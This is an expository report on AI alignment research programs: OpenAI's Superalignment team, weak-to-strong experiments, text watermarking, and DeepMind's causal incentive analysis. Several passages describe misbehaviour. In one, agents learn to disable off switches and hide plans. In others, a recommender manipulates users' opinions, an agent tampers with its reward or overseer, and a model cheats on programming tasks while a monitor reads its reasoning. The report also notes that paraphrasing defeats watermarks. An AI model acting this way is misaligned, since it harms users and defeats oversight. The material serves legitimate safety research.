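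Automatic checks now do some of the work that RLHF might have done, but mostly on tasks where a computer can verify the answer. Companies still need a judge to evaluate a legal strategy or a research plan, and any weakness in the judge's understanding becomes part of the reward.

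## Superalignment and the attempt to reserve resources at OpenAI

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work on systems that didn't exist yet, and promised a large share of its computing power for the problem. The promise had no schedule and no agreed way of measuring the share. The team apparently lost its only powerful advocate after about four months, and it lasted about ten months in all. Its history shows that a promise gives a team little protection when it depends on the goodwill of executives. It is weaker evidence about what a binding commitment could do, because OpenAI never made one.

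### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced that the company would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. The goal was to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years", or by July 2027. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist, led the team with Leike. Most of the earlier alignment team joined it, according to a tweet by Leike reported in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

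The words "to date" limit the promise to a fifth of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, a fixed amount. The South China Morning Post left them out, which made the promise sound like a fifth of everything the company would secure over the four years. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute and so promised 20, or 5 a year. If the company used 50 units in the first year and doubled its use every year, those 5 units would be 10% of the first year's compute but only about 1% of the fourth year's.

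According to a source quoted in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), the team never learned whether to expect 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1–2% for three years with most of the total in the fourth. In the announcement, OpenAI also dedicated the compute to the problem, not specifically to the team, and said it expected many teams to contribute, so it could have counted other alignment work toward the total.

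The Superalignment team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then use a great deal of compute to have it align stronger systems. The team would train the automated researcher using scalable oversight, look for problems in its behavior and internal workings, and deliberately train misaligned models to see whether the team's tests caught them. The team would need the most compute at the end, once it had an automated researcher to run. OpenAI kept this research separate from its work on the safety of ChatGPT, which should have made the research less likely to be absorbed into product work.

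### Learning from a weaker teacher

The team's main published experiment, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), came out in December 2023. The researchers wanted to study how people could supervise systems smarter than themselves. No such system existed yet, so they used a small model in place of the human supervisor. They hoped that a strong model would already have learned, for example, to distinguish programs that do what the user asked from programs that don't, so a weak teacher would only need to draw out that ability.

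The experiment has three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct answers, then have it label new examples. Some of its labels will be wrong.
2. Train a large model, the student, on those labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find the best it could have done.

The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (best possible − teacher).

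If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the copy trained on correct answers 90%, the PGR is 15/30, or 50%. A student that copied its teacher perfectly, mistakes included, would have a PGR of zero.

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family. The largest took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest.

| Task | PGR from simply training on weak labels | What helped |
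|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, and often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, which raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest teacher and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, up to more than 40% when teacher and student were close in size | Having each model teach a slightly larger one |
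| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | Usually about 10%, and almost never above 20% | First training the student on the conversations without the human preferences, which added roughly 10–20 percentage points |

The student models almost always outperformed their teachers, even though training rewarded them for agreeing with those teachers. But they did worst at predicting human preferences, the task closest to RLHF. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably work poorly for superhuman models without further research.

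Longer training could also hurt the student's performance. When the student was much larger than the teacher, it often improved at first and then declined before it had seen every example once, apparently because it was learning the teacher's mistakes. Stopping at the best point would help, but finding that point requires the correct answers. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) later gave this a theoretical basis. Its bounds on the student's error depend on the teacher's accuracy, how well the teacher's confidence matches that accuracy, and the student not fitting the teacher's labels too closely.

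The experiments may overstate how well the method would work with human overseers. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, so they may copy human errors more easily than GPT-4 copied those of a small model. GPT-4 had also read a lot of human writing about tasks like the ones in the tests, whereas superhuman knowledge won't appear in anything people have written. Burns and colleagues acknowledged both problems and began to address the second. They used an old image classifier to train a newer network that had never seen a labeled image, and the newer network still did much better than the classifier. They didn't test whether rewards learned with their method would remain reliable when a model was trained to maximize them.

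An argument about future systems justified this work, as it had amplification and debate, but Burns and colleagues could measure progress on real language models right away. Anyone with a small model and a larger one can run the basic experiment, and OpenAI released code for it. The company also gave the researchers valuable access to the GPT-4 models and the data used to train ChatGPT's reward models, which outsiders couldn't get.

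### How the team lost its compute

In November 2023 Sutskever voted with other board members to fire Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever lost his board seat. He and Leike left the company in May 2024. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining team members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. According to Goldman (2024), Bloomberg reported that the work would become part of the company's broader research.

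Leike complained publicly, under his own name, that his team had struggled for computing power and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He didn't say how much compute the team had received.

Six anonymous sources familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. They said its compute came from the regular budget, which the company reassessed every quarter, and that executives routinely refused requests for extra capacity between budget meetings. According to the sources, Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and chief technology officer Mira Murati was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. The sources feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, partly because of exit agreements that restricted criticism.

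A New Yorker investigation, as summarized by Tech Brew, later gave a more specific figure for the team's share of compute, around 1–2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. The team would also have received 1–2% in the early years under the most delayed schedule that Kahn's source described, so it is hard to prove that OpenAI had broken the literal terms of its promise by May 2024. But a company that meant to deliver most of the compute later would have had little reason to disband the main team that was going to use it.

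Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike on X. They thanked him and wrote that safety work had to "match the stakes of each new model", with a "very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. Kahn took this to mean much more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on future ones. He quotes nothing from their reply about the compute.

The sources disagreed about when the compute shortage began. Five said it got worse after the fight over Altman, because only Sutskever had enough influence to win arguments about compute. Another said the team had been short from the start, which would mean that Sutskever's influence had never been enough. Either way, the team had to compete for compute every quarter, so OpenAI hadn't really set any aside. That supports the product-pressure view more directly than anything in the history of amplification or debate,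 though the evidence that executives refused the requests still comes from anonymous sources. The shortage's effect on the research is less clear. The weak-to-strong experiments went ahead, and one source told Kahn that the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas but didn't describe them.

### After Superalignment

Leike joined Anthropic in late May 2024 to work on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and automated alignment research, much the same agenda he had at OpenAI. Burns and several other members of the team also went to Anthropic. Sutskever cofounded Safe Superintelligence, which says it will sell nothing until it has built safe superintelligence. In August, Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on AGI safety had left. The estimate came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee who had resigned because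 he no longer trusted OpenAI's leaders to handle AGI responsibly.

John Schulman, who took charge of OpenAI's alignment research after Leike, left for Anthropic that same month. Unlike Leike, he said that he wasn't leaving for lack of support and that OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to investing in alignment. He may have said this out of politeness, though he could have chosen not to comment. He and Leike may also have been describing different things, since Schulman was talking about alignment research in general and Leike's team had a particular claim to compute.

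Some of the research also continued at OpenAI. Bowen Baker, one of the weak-to-strong researchers, stayed and led a 2025 study in which a weaker model read the written reasoning of a stronger one and caught it cheating on programming tasks. Unlike in the earlier work, the stronger model was one that OpenAI was training for use.

OpenAI has closed other groups since. In October 2024 it broke up its AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI, when its leader, Miles Brundage, left. It created a Mission Alignment team in September 2024 and disbanded it in February 2026, when its leader, Joshua Achiam, became the company's chief futurist. Neither was mainly a technical research group, despite the second one's name, so these closures are weak evidence about alignment research. They do suggest that OpenAI reorganizes too often for a team's existence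 to guarantee much. Altman told the New Yorker, as quoted by Tech Brew, that his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional AI-safety stuff", but that OpenAI would still run safety projects, "or at least safety-adjacent projects".

### A complexity theorist at OpenAI

Scott Aaronson's research at OpenAI needed little compute, so his time there is a different kind of test. Aaronson studies the limits of quantum computers at the University of Texas at Austin. Leike had read on Aaronson's blog that he might work on alignment if someone showed him a concrete problem. In 2022 Aaronson began a two-year leave at OpenAI, where he worked mostly from home on what became the Superalignment team.

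Aaronson told AXRP (2023) that OpenAI wanted him to apply the mathematics behind debate. The company was most interested in IP = PSPACE, which resembles the 2018 result about debate, except that the judge questions a single untrustworthy expert instead of hearing two debaters. For example, an alien that had solved chess could prove to us in a short exchange whether White can force a win. Christiano, a former student of Aaronson's, had helped persuade OpenAI that such theorems might be a model for supervising AI.

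Aaronson never got beyond the analogy. "White can force a win" has an exact mathematical meaning, but nobody knows how to define "this AI will do what I want" mathematically. In his late 2025 talk *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson suggests that finding such a definition could be 90% of the problem. Sutskever seems to have wanted him to work on it directly. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, given while he was at OpenAI, Aaronson recalls that Sutskever would encourage his projects in their weekly calls and then ask for the mathematical definition of goodness.

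This obstacle had nothing to do with OpenAI's priorities. The company paid Aaronson's salary, let him keep running his quantum computing group and gave him regular access to its chief scientist. He now leads a theory and alignment group in Austin with a three-year grant from Coefficient Giving, and still hopes to do something with debate. But he says he has no systematic answer to what theorists can contribute, only a collection of problems on which they might help. The scientific-limits view therefore fits his part of the program best.

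### A watermark that leaves the probabilities alone

Aaronson looked for a project that OpenAI could use, that addressed a real safety worry and that theory could say something about. He settled on a watermark, a hidden signal in a model's choice of words that would show later that the model had written a text. It works like this:

1. The model gives each possible next token i a probability pᵢ, as usual. (A token is a word or part of one.)
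2. For each candidate, a function with a secret key takes the five-token sequence ending in that candidate and returns a number rᵢ between 0 and 1. The numbers look random to anyone without the key, but the same sequence always gets the same number.
3. The software picks the token with the largest value of rᵢ^(1/pᵢ).
4. To test a text, someone with the key recalculates the number for each token and adds up a score. Tokens chosen by the rule in step 3 tend to have high numbers, so watermarked text gets an unusually high score.

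The rule in step 3 favors high values of r without changing how often the model uses each token. Suppose the model gives "cat" a probability of 75% and "dog" 25%. "Dog" wins when r_dog⁴ is greater than r_cat^(4/3), or in other words when r_dog is greater than the cube root of r_cat. If both numbers behave like random draws, the chance of that is

∫₀¹ (1 − r^(1/3)) dr = 1 − 3/4 = 1/4,

which is the 25% the model gave it. With more tokens, the rule works like a race. Each token's finishing time, −ln(rᵢ)/pᵢ, follows an exponential distribution with rate pᵢ, and the probabilities add up to one, so token i finishes first with probability pᵢ. The guarantee covers one choice at a time. If the same few words come up again, the numbers repeat too, so choices in different places aren't fully independent.

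The signal builds up quickly when the model has real choices. If two tokens are equally likely, the rule picks the one with the higher number, which averages 2/3, compared with 1/2 in text from another source. Over 300 such choices, the numbers total about 200 in watermarked text and 150 in other text, where chance typically shifts the total by about 5. The model has fewer real choices than this in most sentences, and none in a list of the first hundred primes, so such a list can't carry a watermark. Jan Hendrik Kirchner, an OpenAI engineer who later worked on weak-to-strong generalization, built a prototype that seemed to need only a few hundred tokens.

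Changing one word affects only the sequences that contain it, so light editing leaves most of the signal intact. Asking for an essay in French and running it through a translation program removes the signal, as does having another model paraphrase it.

### From prototype to law

When he described the prototype in 2022, Aaronson hoped that OpenAI would include it in future GPT models, but the company never did. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, he says that OpenAI worried, among other things, that customers would hate the watermark and switch to a competitor. In August 2024, the Wall Street Journal, citing internal documents and people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had debated the watermark for about two years and had been able to release it for about one (quoted in Daily Nous, *OpenAI Has Kept Secret an Accurate ChatGPT Detector for Two Years*, 2024). According to the article,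 staff were torn between the company's commitment to transparency and its wish to attract and keep users.

In a survey OpenAI commissioned in April 2023, people worldwide favored a detection tool by four to one, according to the Journal's report as quoted by Willison (2024). But almost 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less with a watermark, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (2026).

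OpenAI gave other reasons when it responded to the Journal's article in an update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). It confirmed that it had a highly accurate text watermark. It said it had prioritized images and audio because they carried higher risks, that rewording or translation could easily defeat the text watermark, and that marking AI text might stigmatize people who write in English as a second language. Aaronson had already acknowledged the weakness to translation, so that objection had a real basis.

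OpenAI then changed its position to comply with the EU's AI Act. On October 5, 2026, it updated *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) to say that it would extend its marking to text in the European Union. It is using a newer method, textGrain, which also hides a statistical signal in word choices. Search Engine Journal reports that in OpenAI's tests, the detector caught about 80% of marked 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token ones when set to wrongly flag about 1% of unmarked text. Replacing a quarter of the words in a 400-token passage with synonyms reduced detection from about 92% to 17%.

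Text watermarks are therefore still easy to defeat, but OpenAI is releasing one anyway where the law requires it. Outside the EU, developers can turn it on for some models, but it is off by default. Technical weakness can't have been the whole reason for the earlier delay, so Aaronson's account of the commercial worry looks more credible. That worry may be fading. Google already marks text from Gemini with a method that Aaronson calls extremely similar to his, and The Indian Express' *OpenAI is adding watermarks to ChatGPT text in the EU* reports that Anthropic is marking text from its new models worldwide. Customers who dislike watermarks therefore have fewer alternatives.

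## Causal incentive analysis: a theory program that lasted at DeepMind

Causal incentive analysis has continued at DeepMind since 2019, through the merger with Google Brain and the push to build Gemini. It probably lasted because it cost DeepMind so little. The work needs hardly any computing power, so nobody had to promise it a share of the company's computers. For most of that time, universities employed most of the researchers, and DeepMind employed Everitt and a few colleagues. The program's survival is only weak evidence against the view that product pressure drives theory out of companies, because a company in a hurry gains little by cutting such a small expense.

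### Reading incentives from a graph

Decision analysts draw influence diagrams to help people make better choices. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, turned the method around and used the diagrams to predict what a machine-learning system will do once training has made it good at its objective. One of their examples is a system that recommends posts to a user. Its diagram has three kinds of nodes:

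- Chance nodes represent facts that the agent doesn't set directly. The recommender has three: the user's original opinions, a model of those opinions, and the user's opinions after seeing the posts.
- Decision nodes represent the agent's choices, in this case which posts to show.
- Utility nodes represent what the agent tries to maximize, in this case clicks.

An arrow from one node to another means that the first affects the second. Arrows into a decision node are information links, which show what the agent can observe when it chooses. The recommender has a link from the model of the user's opinions but none from the opinions themselves, so it gets information about the user only from the model.

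Everitt and colleagues define four incentives and give a test for each that uses only the graph. Value of information applies only to nodes the decision can't affect, while the other three can apply to any node that the agent doesn't choose.

| Incentive | What it means | When the graph allows it |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | The agent would do better if it knew X before deciding | After adding a link from X to the decision, an unblocked path connects X to a utility that the decision affects |
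| Response incentive | Every optimal agent would decide differently if X changed in some way | After deleting links from useless observations, arrows lead from X to the decision |
| Value of control | The agent would do better if it could set X | After the same deletion, arrows lead from X to a utility |
| Instrumental control incentive | The agent can affect its utility by influencing X | Arrows lead from the decision to X and from X to a utility |

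A path is unblocked if the agent could still learn something about one end from the other, given its decision and everything else it observes. Suppose a university trains a model to predict applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Suppose also that race affects which school people attend, the school affects their education, and education affects their grades. Gender affects none of these, so it is a useless observation and the second test deletes its link. The link from high school stays, so arrows lead from race to high school to the predicted grade, and the graph allows a response incentive on race even though the model never sees anyone's race.

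If the university hides the high school, that response incentive disappears. But race now has value of information, because the model no longer gets the same evidence from the high school. If race leaked in through a new input, an accurate model would use it. Response incentives can also be desirable, since designers want an agent to respond to its shutdown button.

Everitt and colleagues prove that all four tests are sound and complete. Soundness means that if a test rules out an incentive, no system with that graph has it. Completeness means that if a test doesn't rule out an incentive, at least one system with that graph has it, so no test based on the arrows alone could rule out more cases. A positive result therefore shows only that the particular system an engineer is building may have the incentive, not how strong it would be. The proofs cover only one decision at a time, although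 that decision can be the choice of a policy, meaning a rule for what to do in every situation.

### Why a recommender would change its users' opinions

In the recommender's diagram, arrows run from the posts to the user's later opinions, and from those opinions to clicks. The graph therefore allows an instrumental control incentive on the opinions. Everitt and colleagues suggest that emotional users may be easier to predict, in which case the recommender could get more clicks by showing posts that stir up strong emotions.

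Suppose the recommender can show calm posts or angry posts, and angry posts make the user angry. Suppose also that a calm user clicks on 50% of calm posts and 40% of angry ones, while an angry user clicks on 70% of angry posts. Calm posts keep the user calm and get a 50% click rate, but angry posts get 70% once they have made the user angry, so a recommender rewarded for clicks will show angry posts.

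The formal definition picks out the part of the result that comes through the user's opinions. Let U be the clicks and X the later opinions, and let X_d be the opinions the user would have had if the agent had chosen d. An instrumental control incentive on X exists if, for every optimal policy and given what the agent observes, there is some d for which

E[U with X set to X_d] ≠ E[U].

On the left, the agent makes its usual choice, but the opinions turn out as they would have under d. The recommender usually chooses angry posts, which get a click rate of 70%. If the user saw those posts but had the opinions of someone who had seen calm ones, the rate would be 40%, and the incentive exists because the two rates differ.

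To remove it, the designers can train a separate model of the user's original preferences and reward the recommender for the clicks that this model predicts. Arrows no longer lead from the later opinions to the utility. The predicted click rate is now 50% for calm posts and 40% for angry ones, so the recommender shows calm posts, and it is still rewarded for finding posts the user likes. However, if the designers train the model on people who have already read hours of angry posts, its predictions will reflect their changed opinions instead of the user's original ones. Everitt and colleagues suggest predicting how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it individually.

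The same analysis applies to an agent that could influence its overseer or rewrite its own reward function. In their 2021 progress report, Everitt and colleagues describe several existing proposals for preventing such tampering. The proposals' inventors hadn't used causal diagrams, but each proposal works by cutting a causal link.

The report also covers a study by Eric Langlois and Everitt of agents that people can interrupt. The diagrams predict different behavior depending on which effects of an interruption the training algorithm takes into account. An algorithm that searches for the policy with the most reward, such as an evolutionary algorithm, should learn to disable its off switch and hide its plans. Q-learning should do neither, because it estimates the value of each action assuming the agent will get to take the best action next. Langlois and Everitt confirmed these predictions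 in small simulated worlds. This is good evidence that the diagrams can predict behavior that matters to engineers, at least when the world is small enough to diagram.

### Christiano's objections

In *AMA*, an online question session in the spring of 2021, Christiano said it was a good idea to apply this kind of analysis to the reinforcement-learning systems that companies deploy, but he doubted that it could solve much of the problem of making them safe. He warned that his opinions were half-baked and that he didn't know all of the research he was commenting on. Carey replied that he basically agreed with Christiano on the facts but was more hopeful about what they implied.

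Christiano's first concern was that most useful systems will have problematic control incentives. If nearly everything worth deploying has them, checking for them can't help anyone decide what to deploy. Carey agreed that removing control incentives on every variable was infeasible. He wanted to focus on particular variables, such as a shutdown button or a person's values, and prove either how to remove the incentive or that removing it was impossible under realistic assumptions. He argued that a proof of impossibility would also be useful because it would justify spending more on learning-based approaches.

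Christiano's second concern follows from the first. If a company is going to use a system despite its bad incentives, it needs to know in much more detail how the system responds to them, and by then a general framework may add little. Carey agreed that researchers would sometimes need more specific quantities. The group had discussed measures of direction, which would show that a particular decision causes a particular outcome, not just that one variable affects another.

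Finally, Christiano thought the graphs missed important incentives. Suppose one model predicts what will happen and another chooses its actions to influence those predictions. He wanted to say that the combined system has an incentive to manipulate the world, but he didn't see an easy way to express this in the formalism. A member of the group answered that diagrams with several agents were meant for such cases, but the theory was unfinished. Carey added that an agent can also have a reason to influence a variable that doesn't lead to its reward, and said the group was starting to study these "side-effect incentives".

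Three years later, Carey's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), answered part of the last objection. It defined impact incentives, which cover an agent's influence on a variable whether that influence helps the agent or is only a side effect. The second objection still stood. Carey writes that the graphical tests show only whether incentives are present, while safety often depends on exactly how much one variable responds to another.

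### Removing the incentive for particular variables

The 2021 paper's fix for the recommender worked for one example. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turned it into a general method, along the lines Carey had described to Christiano. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. A user's political beliefs are an example, because designers might have no ethical way to rank them. The method works like this:

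1. Choose a default action, such as showing posts in the order people wrote them.
2. Estimate how the delicate variables would develop if the agent took the default action.
3. Score each action the agent might take by the reward it would get if the delicate variables developed in that default way.

The agent maximizes U(a, Z_ā), where a is its action, ā is the default action and Z_ā is the delicate part of the world as it would be under the default. The actual effect of a on Z doesn't change the score, so the agent is indifferent to Z, whereas an impact measure would penalize the agent for changing it.

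Indifference is safe only if accidental influence does little harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare a suitable variable to a puzzle box, which opens when someone presses the right spots but not when someone uses it as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly robust in this way, since most people can think critically while others try to influence them in many directions. Proving that any particular variable has this property is an open problem. Beyond a single time step, designers also generally can't identify the effects the method requires through experiments, so they have to rely on a causal model and its assumptions.

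### Finding the agent

All of this assumes that the diagram is correct, including which nodes are decisions. In *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (2022), Kenton, Kumar and colleagues propose to determine that by experiment. They define an agent as a system that would adapt its behavior if its actions affected the world differently.

Their example is a mouse on an icy floor that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. The experimenters change how slippery the ice is and how often the cheese is on each side, and see whether the mouse changes its strategy. If it does, it is making a decision. To find out what the mouse wants, they cut the connection between its position and the cheese. The mouse then stops adapting to the ice, which shows that its position was only a means to an end. It would still respond to a change in how it gets cheese, so the cheese is its goal.

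*Discovering Agents* (2022) proves that the algorithm recovers the correct graph if experimenters can separately change how each variable works. They can do this in a simulated maze, but it would be much harder with a chatbot and its users, because many of the relevant mechanisms are inside people's heads.

### What a robust agent must have learned

Even after designers identify the decisions in a diagram, they need to know how everything else in it is connected, which has led critics to doubt that causal methods are practical. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) reply that a sufficiently capable agent must already have learned these connections, so designers could in principle get them from the agent.

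Their theorem concerns an agent that keeps performing well when its environment changes. The changes are interventions on individual variables, such as giving every patient on a ward a drug, and random mixtures of these interventions. The agent knows which change has occurred but can't retrain. Its regret is how far its expected utility falls short of the best possible. If that regret never exceeds a bound δ under any such change, an observer who knows the utility function can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment from the agent's decisions alone. The model is exact when δ is zero, and for small δ its error grows in proportion to δ. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret.

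The proof looks for the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient without examining them. Treating a sick patient is worth 1 point more than not treating them, and treating a healthy one is worth 1 point less. We want to know q, the chance that exposure to some chemical makes a person sick. We tell the doctor that with probability p the patient certainly has the disease, and otherwise the patient has been exposed to the chemical. The expected gain from treatment is

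p + (1 − p)(2q − 1).

We then raise p from zero until the doctor starts to treat. If that happens at p = 1/3, the gain must be zero there, which gives q = 1/4. We can therefore infer from the doctor's choices that the chemical makes a quarter of people sick, even though the doctor never stated a probability. Richens and Everitt use the same idea to recover every causal relationship that is relevant to the utility, including those between variables the agent never observes.

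The theorem holds for "almost all" environments, leaving out those where effects happen to cancel exactly. It also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't change the parts of the environment that determine its utility. Diagnosis fits this assumption, but the recommender doesn't, because its posts change opinions and opinions change clicks. The assumption excludes every task with a variable between the decision and the utility, so the theorem doesn't cover cases where an agent could have an instrumental control incentive on something like a user's opinions. Richens and Everitt expect to be able to extend the theorem, since they made the assumption mainly to simplify the proofs.

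Carey, who helped start the program, is more doubtful that the theorem makes incentive analysis practical. Real systems don't adapt to every possible change, so they may not have a complete causal model. If they do, it may be spread over millions of weights, where designers can't easily get at it. The definitions of the incentives also combine conditions from two different worlds, such as a user who sees angry posts but has the opinions of someone who saw calm ones. No experiment can create that user, and the theorem shows only that agents can predict the results of experiments that could be run.

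### The successors of 2025 and 2026

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, drop the assumption that actions leave the environment alone. Their agent moves through a world of finitely many states, all of which it can see. Somebody gives it goals, which can be sequences of up to n subgoals, and for each goal it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. They prove that an observer can work out from its choices the probability P that a given action in one state leads to another, with an error of at most

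√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The observer gives the agent goals that the agent can meet in either of two ways. For example, if a maintenance robot can either repair a machine or find an engineer, and it sets off to find the engineer, its choice shows that it thinks this option is more likely to succeed. The observer can work out the probabilities from enough choices of this kind.

If P is 50%, n is 101 and the agent succeeds half as often as the best possible one, the error is at most 10 percentage points. With n at 10,001, it is at most 1 point. So even an unreliable agent must have an accurate model of its environment if it can pursue very long goals. The bound is much less useful for rare events. With n at 101 and the same failure rate, it allows an error of about 0.6 points for an event with a true probability of 0.1%, which is six times the probability itself. This limits what an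 observer could learn from the agent about the accidents that safety researchers worry about most, since these are often rare. An agent that optimizes only for the immediate results of its actions doesn't have to reveal anything about its environment.

This theorem doesn't require changes to the environment, but it recovers less causal knowledge than the 2024 theorem. In a post about the paper, Everitt wrote that agents need less causal knowledge to handle new tasks than to stay robust when the environment changes.

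The two theorems also moved the program away from its original question. In 2019, researchers drew a graph of an agent's situation to predict its behavior. By 2025, they started with the behavior and asked what the agent must know or want. Everitt's other papers from 2025 include *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* and *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), the long version of the older incentive framework, appeared in a journal in 2025.

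Researchers elsewhere have taken up both lines of work. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) cites the two world-model theorems. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) builds on the mathematics behind the diagrams and lists how others have used it, including to define deception and manipulation.

### Why the program lasted

The program began in 2019 at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), where Carey recalls talking with Everitt about the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal models, which seemed like they might apply to AI safety. They founded the Causal Incentives Working Group in late 2020, and within about a year it had four papers accepted at major conferences and journals.

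DeepMind never had to pay for most of the group. Slides by Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023), in *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, list 13 members, of whom only Everitt and Richens worked at Google DeepMind. The others were at universities, mostly Oxford and Imperial College London. A list that Richens and Everitt showed at a conference in May 2024 also has 13 names, and again only those two were from the company. A few other DeepMind researchers, including Kenton, wrote papers with the group but are on neither list. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) paid for Carey's doctorate. The experiments ran in small simulations, so the group, unlike the Superalignment team, didn't have to compete for computing power.

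Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, also co-wrote several of the early papers, including *Agent Incentives*. His involvement can only have helped the program, but it doesn't show that he ever had to defend it or that anyone at DeepMind wanted to end it.

Relying on doctoral students affected what the group worked on. In his 2021 reply to Christiano, Carey conceded that the group hadn't engaged much with safety in the previous year, partly because "the projects have had to fit within people's PhDs", and he expected the same in the year ahead. A doctoral student needs results that examiners and journals will accept, and a complete test for value of information is a safer choice than an attempt to make a real system controllable. In his thesis, Carey recommends that future work start from safety problems and use the incentive concepts where they help, rather than develop the concepts first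 and then look for applications. His own chapter on shutdown does this. It finds that an AI system is guaranteed not to harm its overseer if the system is obedient and cautious and the overseer is vigilant.

University partners made the program cheap for DeepMind to keep but probably slowed its progress toward practical use. A team of full-time DeepMind researchers might have moved faster, though DeepMind would have been more tempted to move them to Gemini.

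The dates don't fit the product-pressure view well. The Causal Incentives Working Group lists five papers from 2021, four from 2022 and six from 2023, the year of the merger, and Everitt was an author of five of those six. The 2023 figure partly reflects earlier work, since papers take time to appear and *Discovering Agents* was already public before ChatGPT. But the 2025 theorem came out more than two years after ChatGPT, and all four of its authors worked at Google DeepMind. By then the company was relying less on outside students for this research, the opposite of what one would expect if it were pushing theory out. There is also little for rivals to copy in a theorem about idealized agents, which may have helped it get through DeepMind's approval rules.

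The program looks more like the small, lasting group you would expect from Cohen and Levinthal's argument about absorptive capacity, though DeepMind has apparently never given that as its reason for keeping the program.

### Who stayed, and who used the work

The DeepMind side of the program has been stable. Richens, like Everitt, has stayed, and a May 2026 profile lists him on Google DeepMind's alignment team. Farquhar, who had positions at Oxford and DeepMind when he wrote the path-specific paper, is a senior researcher on the company's AGI safety team, according to MATS's *Sebastian Farquhar*.

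Oxford closed FHI, the original home of the group's Oxford side, in April 2024, and Carey completed his thesis that June. Most of the other members had never been DeepMind employees, so their later moves are weak evidence about the company. In May 2024, James Fox and Lewis Hammond were still at Oxford, and Francis Rhys Ward and Matt MacDermott, who wrote much of the group's work on deception and intention, were at Imperial.

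There is no documented case of Google using the diagrams to change a deployed product. Carey calls the effort to apply incentive concepts to safe AI design a "partial success" and counts only a handful of practical follow-ups. In one, path-specific objectives reduced how much a simulated recommender changed its users' preferences. In another, *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), Ward and colleagues developed a way to test for intention using behavior alone and applied it to language models. Others have proposed using incentive concepts in safety audits.

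Carey's explanation is mostly technical. To stop a recommender from gaining by manipulation, its designers would need either the system's own causal model of how it manipulates people or data on how people's preferences would change without the manipulation. Most leading AI systems don't use explicit causal models, and the data may be expensive. The safer recommender might also perform worse, which would give a company a commercial reason not to use it even if the technical problems were solved. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) raises a more basic difficulty by classifying the analysis as descriptive, since a graph shows which incentives a system has but doesn't create new ones. An engineer still has to build the mechanism that makes an agent respond to a better incentive, and then measure whether its behavior changes.

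## Impact measures: why DeepMind's side-effect research wound down

DeepMind's research on impact measures probably ended because of problems with the method, not because of the company's products. Krakovna published her last paper on side effects in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, and by 2022 she had decided that the measures weren't very useful for alignment. She gave her view in a single sentence, and DeepMind has apparently never given a reason for ending the research. But she and others had already published most of the objections that could have led her to that conclusion.

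### Charging an agent for damage

A side effect is a change an agent makes to the world that its task doesn't require. Suppose a robot has to carry a box across a room quickly, and a vase stands on the shortest path. If the designers reward only speed, the robot will break the vase. They could subtract points for broken vases, but then they would have to do the same for the lamp, the mirror and everything else in the room.

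Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, looked for one penalty that would cover all of these. Their agent receives

reward = r − β × d(s; s′).

Here r is the task reward, s is the state of the world after the agent acts, and s′ is the baseline state that the designers compare it with. The deviation d measures how far s is from s′, and β sets the weight given to that deviation.

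The penalty should still allow necessary damage, such as breaking eggs for an omelette. Suppose that breaking an egg or a vase gives a deviation of 0.5 and that β is 10, so the penalty for each is 5 points. A robot that loses only 1 point by walking around the vase will do so, but it will still break the eggs for an omelette worth 50 points. A flat ban on irreversible changes would rule out the omelette whatever its value.

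Designers can choose the baseline and the deviation separately. Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines:

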